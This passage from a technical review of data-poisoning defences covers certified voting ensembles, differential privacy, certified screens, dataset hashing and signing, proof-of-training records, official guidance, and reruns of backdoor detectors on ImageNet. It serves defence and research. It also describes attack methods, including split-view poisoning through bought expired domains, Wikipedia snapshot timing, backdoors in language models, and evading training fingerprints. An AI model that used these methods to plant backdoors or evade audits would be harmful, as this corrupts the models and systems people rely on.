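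The gain comes from knowing which d models an item can reach. With k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 models, and each item can reach 16 of them. If all 16 voted for the winner, an attacker who controls their votes can shrink the lead by 32. If 8 voted for the winner, 4 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes, turning them all to the runner-up shrinks the lead by 8 × 2 + 4 × 1, or 20. The proof adds up the damage from the most damaging groups of models, and the total is never worse than in the original method.

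On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the improved method raised the share of test images that were correct and certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but the developer had to train and run 1,600 models instead of 50. About 38% of the images got a larger certificate, by an average of 1.2 items. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.8 percentage points, on traffic signs. Wang and colleagues' baseline figures also show an effect of k that the median doesn't capture, which is that more parts help against a larger attack. Against 20 changes, the original method certified 34.0% of CIFAR-10 images with 250 parts and 19.4% with 50.

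A guarantee can require fewer models if it drops the assumption that one item controls a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to move each model's vote to each other class, then find the combination that changes the result with the fewest label changes. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than 1,000 parts without it, using one-hundredth as many models.

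The result covers only attackers who change labels, and the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes training mathematically simple. Even so, it suggests that many of the drawbacks of voting come from a pessimistic proof, and better proofs might reduce them for other attacks.

### Voting on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting defences on a larger dataset, the 1.28 million images of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They also shrank the models to save compute. A network's compute grows roughly with the square of its width, so k networks with their widths divided by √k should together need about as much compute as one full-width network.

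| Models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Correct on first guess | Correct class among 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 18.3% | 83.2% |

Training was faster than for the single model. Prediction slowed less than it would have with full-sized networks, but throughput still fell from about 3,700 images a second to 640 because the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, doesn't shrink with the square of the width. The loss of accuracy is a much more serious problem. With 16 models, top-1 accuracy falls by about two thirds, and no certificate can cover more than 8 of the 1.28 million items.

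Voting protected against real attacks well beyond what the proof covers. With 32 poisoned images and a large black square as the trigger, a backdoor succeeded on 70.3% of triggered images against a single model and 22.5% against 16 voting models. With 384, voting made almost no difference. A one-pixel trigger needed more poisoned images to work, but the gap between one model and 16 was wider. With 1,281 poisoned images, that attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against one model and 0.35% against 16.

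Wang and Feizi point out that splitting the data leaves the poison rate in each part about the same, so voting helps only if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned items, not just a certain share. Language-model backdoors seem to need a certain number, so splitting 250 poisoned documents among three models would leave about 83 for each, which is probably too few. Nobody seems to have tested this extrapolation. The attacker could insert about three times as many documents, or twice as many if they could direct them to two of the three parts. Wang and Feizi's hash makes such targeting harder by multiplying each pixel value by a random number before adding up the results.

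### When more data allows a larger certificate

Wang and Feizi offer a rule for choosing k, the number of parts. If one model needs n items to reach acceptable accuracy, a dataset of N items supports about N/n parts, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio. A developer can estimate n by training one model on a small fraction of the data, without building the whole ensemble.

If the number of items per model, n, stays fixed, a larger dataset allows a larger certificate. For example, if a task needs 10,000 items per model, a million items allow 100 parts and a certificate of at most 50 items, while a billion allow 100,000 parts and a certificate of at most 50,000. The maximum is 0.005% of the dataset in both cases. A larger dataset therefore neither helps nor hinders an attacker who poisons a constant share of the data, but it puts one who can place only a fixed number of items at a disadvantage.

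The developer also doesn't have to run 100,000 models, because certifying against 250 poisoned items takes about 500 parts, each with its own model, if the vote is unanimous, and somewhat more in practice. Once the dataset is large enough to support that many models, extra data can improve each one. For a simple classifier trained on a very large dataset, a provable guarantee could reduce accuracy only slightly, though each prediction would still need about 500 model runs.

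The assumption that n is fixed fails for large language models. Developers enlarge the model along with the corpus, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so n grows in step with N and the ratio stays near 1. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens in each, enough by the same rule for a model of 26 million parameters. Five hundred such models would take far less compute to train than the original, but they would also be far less capable.

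A skewed dataset causes a similar problem, because a class with fewer than k examples is missing from some of the k parts. In *RPP*'s test of 50-part voting on CIFAR-10 against nine changed labels, certified accuracy was 56.2% with equal-sized classes and 14.8% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest. The skewed sets were also smaller, which explains part of the drop.

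Better proofs cannot entirely remove this tradeoff. A certificate that covers 250 deletions guarantees that removing any 250 documents leaves the answer unchanged. A language model's answer about an obscure village may depend on only a few dozen documents, so any method that certifies that answer against 250 deletions also prevents the model from learning it. A certificate for insertions alone has nearly the same problem, since 250 false documents would outnumber the true ones.

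### Certificates for language models

Accuracy falls less if the models can share something that the developer trusts. Levine and Feizi adapted the original method to attackers who change only labels. They trained one feature extractor on all the images without labels and split only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was right 89.0% of the time and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels.

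In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply a similar idea to fine-tuning. They took 50,000 examples that teach a model to call software tools, split them into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to switch the vote to another valid tool call. This is almost the maximum for 500 models and requires nearly unanimous votes. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

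Each request took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel on 500 GPUs would remove the delay but use just as much compute. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the earlier ones, made prediction about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one word alters the input for every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between certifying that nothing in the answer changes and certifying that a particular harmful answer cannot appear. They tested both on 20 models trained on human preferences between answers. With plain voting on one of the base models, the part of the answer guaranteed not to change averaged 6.1 tokens when one training example could be changed and 0.5 tokens when nine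 could be. The guarantee against a particular harmful answer was more useful, at 20.8 and 9.2 tokens respectively.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the voters start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published certificate of this kind for a language model's pretraining data. The 500-part calculation suggests why voting is unlikely to provide one at the present scale of models, at least against a few hundred poisoned documents.

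### Differential privacy

Another provable approach trains a single model and limits how much any one item can affect it. Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, requires that for any two datasets that differ in one item, and for any outcome,

P(outcome with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it).

The probabilities come from random noise that the developer adds during training, usually after capping the size of each record's gradient. A small ε means strong protection. Most developers use a version that adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. Wang and colleagues note that the same property helps against poisoning, since a model that barely responds to any one record will barely respond to a poisoned one.

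Each additional poisoned item multiplies the bound on the chance of a harmful behaviour by e^ε, so m items multiply it by e^(mε). Suppose the chance without poison is one in a million and ε = 1. Ten poisoned items could raise it to at most 2.2%, which is a useful guarantee. With 14 items, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With 250 items, the multiplier is e^250, or about 4 × 10^108. An attack with 250 items might still fail, but the proof can't rule out success.

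Keeping the bound at 1% for 250 items would require ε of about 0.037. At a given dataset size, this takes far more noise than ε = 1, which lowers accuracy. The same noise matters less when the model averages over more items. For a task of fixed difficulty, ε can therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the number of items the guarantee covers can grow with the dataset. Large language models again gain less, because they grow along with their data. At any scale, differential privacy has the advantage over voting that each prediction needs only one model run.

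### A certified screen

Some guarantees apply to the step that screens the data instead of the trained model. *RPP*, the certified detector for labelled images, looks for images whose predictions change unusually little under noise, because a backdoor trigger tends to hold the prediction steady. The developer trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image three times, and records the average change in the model's class probabilities. The developer then sets the cut-off using the same measurement on about 100 images they trust to be clean.

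One guarantee limits the false positive rate to at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is a chosen error level and n is the number of trusted images, provided those images come from the same distribution as the clean images under inspection. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is 6.0% for a dataset of any size. The rate stayed within this limit in a separate check on clean images held out of the dataset, but reached 31.2% in the main detection experiments. This is plausibly because the preliminary model had trained on the images it was screening, which made its predictions steadier on them than on the trusted images, so the two groups no longer matched.

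The other guarantee concerns detection. It holds when the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, measured as the total change to the pixels, satisfies

σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)] ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the model's confidence in the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and q is an upper limit on the chance that the model assigns a noisy, trigger-free image to that class. ζ is the cut-off score, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The proof also assumes that noise lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's class.

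The range can be narrow. With invented values of σ = 1, p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, it runs from about 1.3 to 3.6 at a cut-off of 0.5, which is typical for balanced data in the study, and from 3.57 to 3.61 at a cut-off of 0.001, which is typical for its most skewed data. Checking the condition also requires the trigger, which a developer screening unknown data does not have. The guarantee therefore describes a class of attacks that the screen must catch, but cannot certify that a particular dataset is clean. In one test with deliberately weak triggers and a 10% poison rate, the screen caught 99.7% of the poison when the classes were balanced and 46.5% when they were most skewed.

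Scoring a digit took 0.006 seconds on an A100 GPU. At 0.036 seconds each, a billion ImageNet pictures would take about 410 GPU-days. Training the preliminary model took up to 3.65 hours in the experiments, and training time also rises with the size of the dataset because the model has to learn the trigger from the suspect data.

A 6% limit on the false-positive rate may be enough for a developer who discards the flagged pictures. Human review would require a far lower rate, but with n trusted clean pictures the guaranteed limit can never fall below 1/(n + 1). In the earlier billion-document example, half the flags would be correct at a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The developer would need more than a million trusted clean pictures to guarantee that rate.

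## What do hashes, signatures and training records protect?

The certified screen RPP needs a set of pictures that the developer trusts to be clean, but somebody could swap the pictures after the developer has checked them. Cryptography can expose such a swap with very little computation, however large the dataset. It can't detect poison that was already in the data when somebody first recorded them.

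### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. Removing one comma from a document changes the hash completely, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical.

Hashing takes one pass through the data. One modern processor core can hash 1 GB per second, so 10 TB takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A billion documents of 4 kilobytes each add up to 4 TB and take a little over an hour. The gradient screen GradSentry takes nearly a year on one GPU to process the same number of documents.

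The hashes also need protection, because an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash stored next to it. Publishers solve this by computing one hash over the whole list of hashes and signing it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then use this digital signature to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that list. If the publisher arranges the hashes in a tree, with each hash covering the two below it, a developer can check any one of a billion items by computing about 30 hashes.

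A valid signature shows who signed the data and that nobody without the key has changed them since. It doesn't show that the signer read the data, so a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot can still have a valid signature from its publisher.

### Datasets that change after publication

Publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because copying hundreds of terabytes of other people's pictures is expensive and legally risky. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. The $60 in the NSA guidance is their estimate, at July 2023 prices, of the cost of controlling at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M (about 41,000 or 75,000 images) for a year. They call this attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and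 the developer see different content at the same address.

The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay fixed in the published list. To test whether changing only the pictures can poison a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, using only addresses on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The CLIP model they trained on this copy gave the target picture the attacker's chosen wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat a harmless picture as indecent worked over 90% of the time.

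A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000. To see whether people still downloaded the older datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked whether anyone had already poisoned CC3M or LAION-400M this way, and found no signs of it.

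### What a strict check throws away

One proposed defence is for curators to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image and for download programs to discard any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely, provided the curator computed the hash before the attack. But it also discards every harmless image that a website has cropped, resized or recompressed.

Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018, so they could measure how many images a strict hash check would discard. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. As a screen for swapped images, it has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of about 62%, which is far higher than that of most content screens.

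A dataset less than five years old would probably lose less, but it could still lose a lot. In LAION-400M, 175 million of 408 million images had changed within five months of release, according to a comparison of CLIP vectors that should ignore very small differences. Nobody had kept the original files, so differences in how the two sets of vectors were produced may explain some of these apparent changes.

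A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image is resized or compressed, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's, so the researchers don't consider perceptual hashes a meaningful defence.

A developer could instead investigate when a hash check fails. When Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for past attacks, they looked for domains whose images had changed and that also seemed to have a new owner. Among domains hosting more than ten images, only three met both conditions, even with the strict hash comparison. One belonged to a speculator who served adverts in place of the pictures, and the other two had not in fact changed owners. A developer who discarded changed images only from domains with new owners would therefore lose very few. The researchers used this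 method to find attacks and did not test it as a defence. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

### Have publishers adopted hashes?

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the study first appeared (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not include hashes.

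Publishing hashes also gives no protection if nobody checks them. Two older face-image datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with hashes. For each, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could verify the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run that check separately.

Some data have no trustworthy original to hash. As the NSA guidance points out, nobody curates a general web crawl before it reaches the developer, so a hash can protect it only from the moment of collection. This gap is large because nearly all the documents available for a corpus such as Dolma 3 come from a general crawl.

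Wikipedia's snapshots have a similar problem, and Carlini and colleagues recommend changing their timing. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, and editors take about 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. Visiting articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from malicious edits timed to the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The researchers estimate that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught by moderators from 50% to 90%.

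Both remedies assume that a moderator recognises a bad edit, and they would work less well where there are few moderators. An attacker could poison a median of 8.2% of articles across the non-English editions the researchers studied, and 25.3% in the worst case, compared with 6.5% in English. These estimates ignore limits on how fast one person can edit, so real attacks would reach fewer articles.

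### Proving what a model was trained on

Signing a dataset doesn't verify what happens once training begins. A company that buys a finished model can't tell whether the seller trained it on the signed dataset alone or secretly added 250 documents. The seller may not know either, if an employee or intruder altered the data on its way to the GPUs.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a remedy called proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves intermediate states of the model along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that they lead to the saved states. The saved states can take up a lot of storage. A model with 2 billion parameters typically needs about 24 GB per saved state, because the training program also keeps two running averages for each weight. Saving a state after each of 100,000 updates would take 2.4 petabytes. If the trainer saved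 less often, the verifier would have to repeat more of the training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace the saved states with small fingerprints. For every update, their program records:

- a fingerprint of the model's weights before and after the update
- a hash of the optimiser state (the running averages) before and after
- a hash of the batch of training data

The program makes the weight fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which shrinks it, and hashing the result. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature from a key that the program uses once and discards, so nobody can edit an old record without breaking the chain.

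The program then derives a random number from the new record, and in 1% of cases this number triggers a check. The program repeats the update with the declared training code and data and compares the result with the record. The trainer can't cheat only on unchecked updates, because the choice of which updates to check depends on a record that the trainer has already committed to. The program also measures the size of the training code, so nobody can hide a dataset inside it.

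Recording made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. Those figures come from runs across two GPUs, where the program can copy data while the GPUs are busy communicating, so they may not hold on one GPU or on thousands. If they did, recording would have added about 14 GPU-days to Hu and colleagues' pretraining of a 4-billion-parameter model, less than half the GPU time needed to screen its corpus with GradSentry.

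The alternatives are slower or weaker. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it or seeing its inputs, but Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters could need over three minutes per update. A faster statistical method from 2023 works because language models briefly fit recently seen data unusually well. It can confirm that the trainer used the declared data, but it often misses undeclared data, which is what someone planting a backdoor would add.

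### How many updates to check

If the trainer alters k updates and the program checks each update with probability p, the chance of catching at least one altered update is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Updates altered (k) | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

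This is the formula for finding poison in a random sample of a corpus, and the total number of updates again makes no difference. But sampling works much better here than it does for screening data, because a buyer can reject the whole model after one failed check.

Rare substitutions take more checking to catch. Checking about 1.8% of updates gives a 99% chance of catching at least one of 250 altered updates, but if only 10 were altered, the same chance requires checking 37%. The program has to run each checked update twice, so raising the share checked from 1% to 10% would add at least 9% to the computation.

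An attacker could exploit this by packing many poisoned documents into a few updates, though the attack would probably need more documents, because each has less effect when many share an update. Nobody has measured how few updates are enough to install a backdoor in a large model, and the right checking rate depends on that number.

Liu and Sharma tested the system by substituting, adding and removing training sequences. When it checked 1% of updates, it detected all three kinds of change at almost exactly the predicted rates. Detection was nearly certain at the amounts of poison that earlier studies had found effective.

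Their proof is weaker against an attacker who designs changes to preserve the fingerprint. Training on a different batch alters nearly every weight and the optimiser state, which a check compares in full, so each such update goes undetected with probability at most 1 − p. But an attacker might instead change a few weights directly, chosen so that the weight fingerprint stays the same. The proof shows that such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every matrix row it touches, where l is the width of the shrunken matrix, but a check compares only one randomly chosen weight. With invented values of l = 20, 2 billion weights and p = 1%, the guaranteed chance of catching a change to a single row is about one in ten billion per update.

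Researchers tested this attack on a model with 100 million parameters, trying to change its output on chosen malicious text while preserving its ordinary behaviour and its fingerprint. The system still detected every meaningful change, and trying harder to preserve the fingerprint made it more difficult to change the malicious output without damaging the model's ordinary behaviour. The test used passages of only 64 tokens, so a more determined attacker might do better.

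The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer has full control of the machine and perhaps months to study it. Their formal proof instead assumes a zero-knowledge system, which would be slower.

Even a perfect training record would not reveal poison in the declared data. If a trainer downloads a poisoned web page in good faith and declares it, every check succeeds. The system's guarantees also don't cover the weights that training starts from, so a backdoor in a pretrained model survives in a perfectly documented fine-tuning run. The record is still useful once somebody identifies a poisoned passage. It includes hashes of short runs of tokens, so others can search for the passage in the training data of every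 recorded model, though they will find only exact copies.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

The May 2025 information sheet on AI data security from the NSA and its partners applies most of these tools, but not proofs of training. The agencies wrote it for defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure, according to *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The guidance is not binding.

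The agencies ask curators to attach a hash to every raw item and developers to discard any item that fails the check at download, though they don't estimate how much good data would be lost. Developers should sign a dataset when they receive it, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. The agencies want signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Developers should also keep the data in a signed database that only accepts additions, so that a resized image becomes a new entry and the old one remains. Under the NSA guidance, a developer whose database fails its certificate check before a training run should abort the run and audit the data.

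The sheet's advice on tampering is sound, but its advice on poison that was in the data from the start is less reliable. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly changes as the amount of clean data grows. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data.

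According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The Act does not specify a technique or a minimum recall. A provider could presumably cite hashes and signatures among its measures, but they would address only tampering.

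The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

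## Do detectors that work on small datasets work on large ones?

Hashes and signatures can't reveal poison that was in the data from the start, so a developer still needs a detector. Most published detectors have good results on a few tens of thousands of small images. When researchers ran a selection of defences on a million larger images, nearly all the defences failed, though dataset size may not be the main reason. The fullest evidence comes from Abad and colleagues, who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reran about 15 of the defences.

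### What the papers tested

The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. More than 73% of them tested their defence on the small image sets MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, the set of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues give 73% as the share that used only the two small sets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets.)

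About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The five attacks that papers tested most often are all from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, so readers of the rest cannot estimate how much compute it would need on a larger dataset.

Many papers also left out clean accuracy. At the AI conferences, about 65% reported the attack success rate but only 48% reported clean accuracy, and at the security conferences the figures were 80% and 39%. A defence that ruins the model can reduce the attack success rate to zero, because a model that recognises nothing doesn't respond to the trigger.

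### Rerunning the defences on ImageNet

Abad and colleagues tested their selection on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They used four model types and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, with unpoisoned runs for comparison. Of their five attacks, BadNets adds a visible patch to images, Blended adds a faint overlay and WaNet warps them slightly. These three and AdvDoor also change the labels, while Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The study took more than 3,000 runs and over 170 days of computing.

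About half of the defences work on an already trained model, and only two act before training, so the results are better evidence about backdoor defences in general than about screens. The table shows results for some of the defences at a poison rate of 1%, averaged over models and attacks. The top row shows the results without a defence, averaged over all poison rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
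|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept the model accurate and stopped the attacks. BadExpert kept accuracy but let most attacks through. With I-BAU, the attack success rate was 0.9%, but the model classified only 2% of ordinary images correctly.

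Poison probably didn't cause NAD's result. Its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and it was just as low when the data contained no poison. The attack success rate was 50% in those unpoisoned runs too. A model that gives the same answer for every picture would produce such figures, since its attack success rate is 100% if that answer is the attacker's class and 0% otherwise.

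Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's attack success rate varied between datasets, using the average distance from the mean. A defence with rates of 10%, 20% and 90% on the three datasets would score about 33 points. The three most consistent defences were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet, the first two badly damaged the model, and PDB failed to run. A consistent attack success rate alone is therefore a poor sign that a defence scales.

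Some defences failed because they needed too much time or memory. PDB, AIBD and a method that clusters the training data did not finish within 10 hours, although PDB was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Some ImageNet runs reached a 24-hour limit, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. The researchers attribute these failures to clustering and repeated optimisation, which scale badly with the number of items. A developer protecting an expensive model could wait longer than 10 hours, but a method whose running time grows quadratically would soon take too long for them as well.

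### Attacks that fail without a defence

A low attack success rate is evidence that a defence works only if the attack succeeds without the defence. Two of the five attacks that Abad and colleagues tested failed on ImageNet even with no defence, according to the paper's appendix. Across all models, AdvDoor succeeded on at most 0.07% of triggered images and Narcissus on at most 1.7%. Both worked on CIFAR-100, where AdvDoor's success rate averaged 99% and Narcissus's averaged 69%.

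The researchers left those two attacks out of their ImageNet comparisons, where Meta-Sift succeeded against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Without a defence, these three attacks succeeded 81%, 88% and 54% of the time on average. All three change the labels, so the study provides no evidence about clean-label poison on a large dataset.

At low poison rates, it also matters whether the attack works without the defence. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a defence for models that answer questions about images. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, three attacks succeeded 57% to 100% of the time without the defence and less than 3% of the time with it. At 0.1%, none of the three attacks worked without the defence. The paper concludes that the defence was unnecessary at that rate, which is fair for those attacks on that dataset. But a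 larger dataset poisoned at the same rate would contain more poisoned items, which might be enough for the attacks to work.

### The defence that failed the small test

Tests on small datasets can also lead developers to reject a defence that works on large ones. Meta-Sift was the one defence that worked on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was about 12%, against 80% for undefended models trained on clean data. Its accuracy was no better when the training data contained no poison.

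The likely explanation for this reversal weakens the ImageNet result. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) introduced Meta-Sift as a way to supply other defences with a small set of clean examples. Meta-Sift relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data has a large loss on poisoned items. After two passes through the dataset, it can confidently pick out about 5% of the items as clean.

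Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and according to *SAGE*, Meta-Sift's default is to select 1,000 images. That is ten images per class on CIFAR-100, which would explain an accuracy of 12%. On ImageNet it is one image per class, which is too few to train a model from scratch to 71% accuracy. The transformer in the study scored 91% on CIFAR-100 without a defence, a level that normally requires pretraining on a much larger dataset. If the ImageNet models also started from pretrained weights, they may already have been able to recognise the 1,000 classes. A little extra training on a few clean images would then have left them accurate and free of the backdoor. In that case, the result would show that a developer with a trustworthy pretrained model can avoid most of the suspect data, but it would reveal little about whether Meta-Sift can screen a million images.

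### Is it size or difficulty?

Abad and colleagues kept the default settings because they considered this the fairest comparison, but they accept that it probably understates how well several of the defences work. They also acknowledge that they tested only images and only 15 of 183 defences. When they ran one attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with a poison rate of 0.5%, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

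Yan, Mo and colleagues raise a similar concern about text in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Detectors of backdoored language models do well on standard benchmarks, but it was unclear whether they would find backdoors planted in other ways, so the researchers varied the planting method.

A larger problem is that the three datasets differ in much more than size. Defences did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. PDB, for example, kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST with under 10% attack success, but on CIFAR-100, at a 1% poison rate, it had 65% accuracy and 37% attack success. Size cannot explain that drop, because CIFAR-100 has fewer training images than MNIST. But CIFAR-100 has harder pictures and ten times as many classes as MNIST, and ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100.

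The number of classes affects a detector directly. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on a share ε of all images and relabels them as one target class. If the dataset has K classes of equal size, the poisoned share of the target class is

Kε / (Kε + 1 − ε).

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned items must already belong to the target class, so the poison rate cannot exceed 1/K. The table gives the results of both formulas for the three datasets.

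| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Poisoned share of the target class when ε = 1% | Highest possible clean-label poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 50% | 1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 91% | 0.1% |

Some detectors assume that poisoned items are a minority within their class. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. That group would usually be the poison on MNIST, but at the same poison rate on ImageNet it would be the clean images. Spectral Signatures also looks for unusual items class by class, which may be one reason it did badly in the ImageNet runs. These problems do not come from the number of images, and they would not arise in the same form for a web corpus without classes.

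Clean-label attacks can alter only images already in the target class, which helps the defender. On ImageNet, Narcissus could not match the other attacks' poison rates even by altering every image in that class, which may be why it failed. AdvDoor also failed, and its failure must have another cause because it changes labels and is not subject to this limit.

Class balance also affects how well detectors work. In *RPP*'s tests, a detector called SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% of clean images when the classes were equal in size and 54% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

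Small and large datasets often differ in resolution too. A 3 × 3 pixel trigger covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR image but only 0.02% of an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. The ImageNet image also has 49 times as many pixels to process, so a defence can be much slower even on the same number of images.

Comparisons across dataset sizes can hold either the poison rate or the number of poisoned images constant. At a 1% rate, CIFAR-100 contains 500 poisoned images and ImageNet about 12,800. An attacker who can place only 500 images would poison 0.04% of ImageNet, far below the lowest rate in the study. Experiments with language models suggest that the count matters more than the rate for backdoors, so the ImageNet tests may model a much stronger attacker than the CIFAR-100 tests do.

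A developer can attribute a change in a detector's performance to dataset size only if they vary the number of items while keeping the classes, resolution and model the same, and state whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned items stayed fixed. Otherwise, any of these factors could explain why a detector does better or worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

### Attack results depend on the setup too

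An early study, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), varied dataset size in this way, but tested attacks instead of defences. It kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of one targeted attack, convex polytope, fell from 100% to 26%. A clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, and the success rates of two other attacks roughly doubled.

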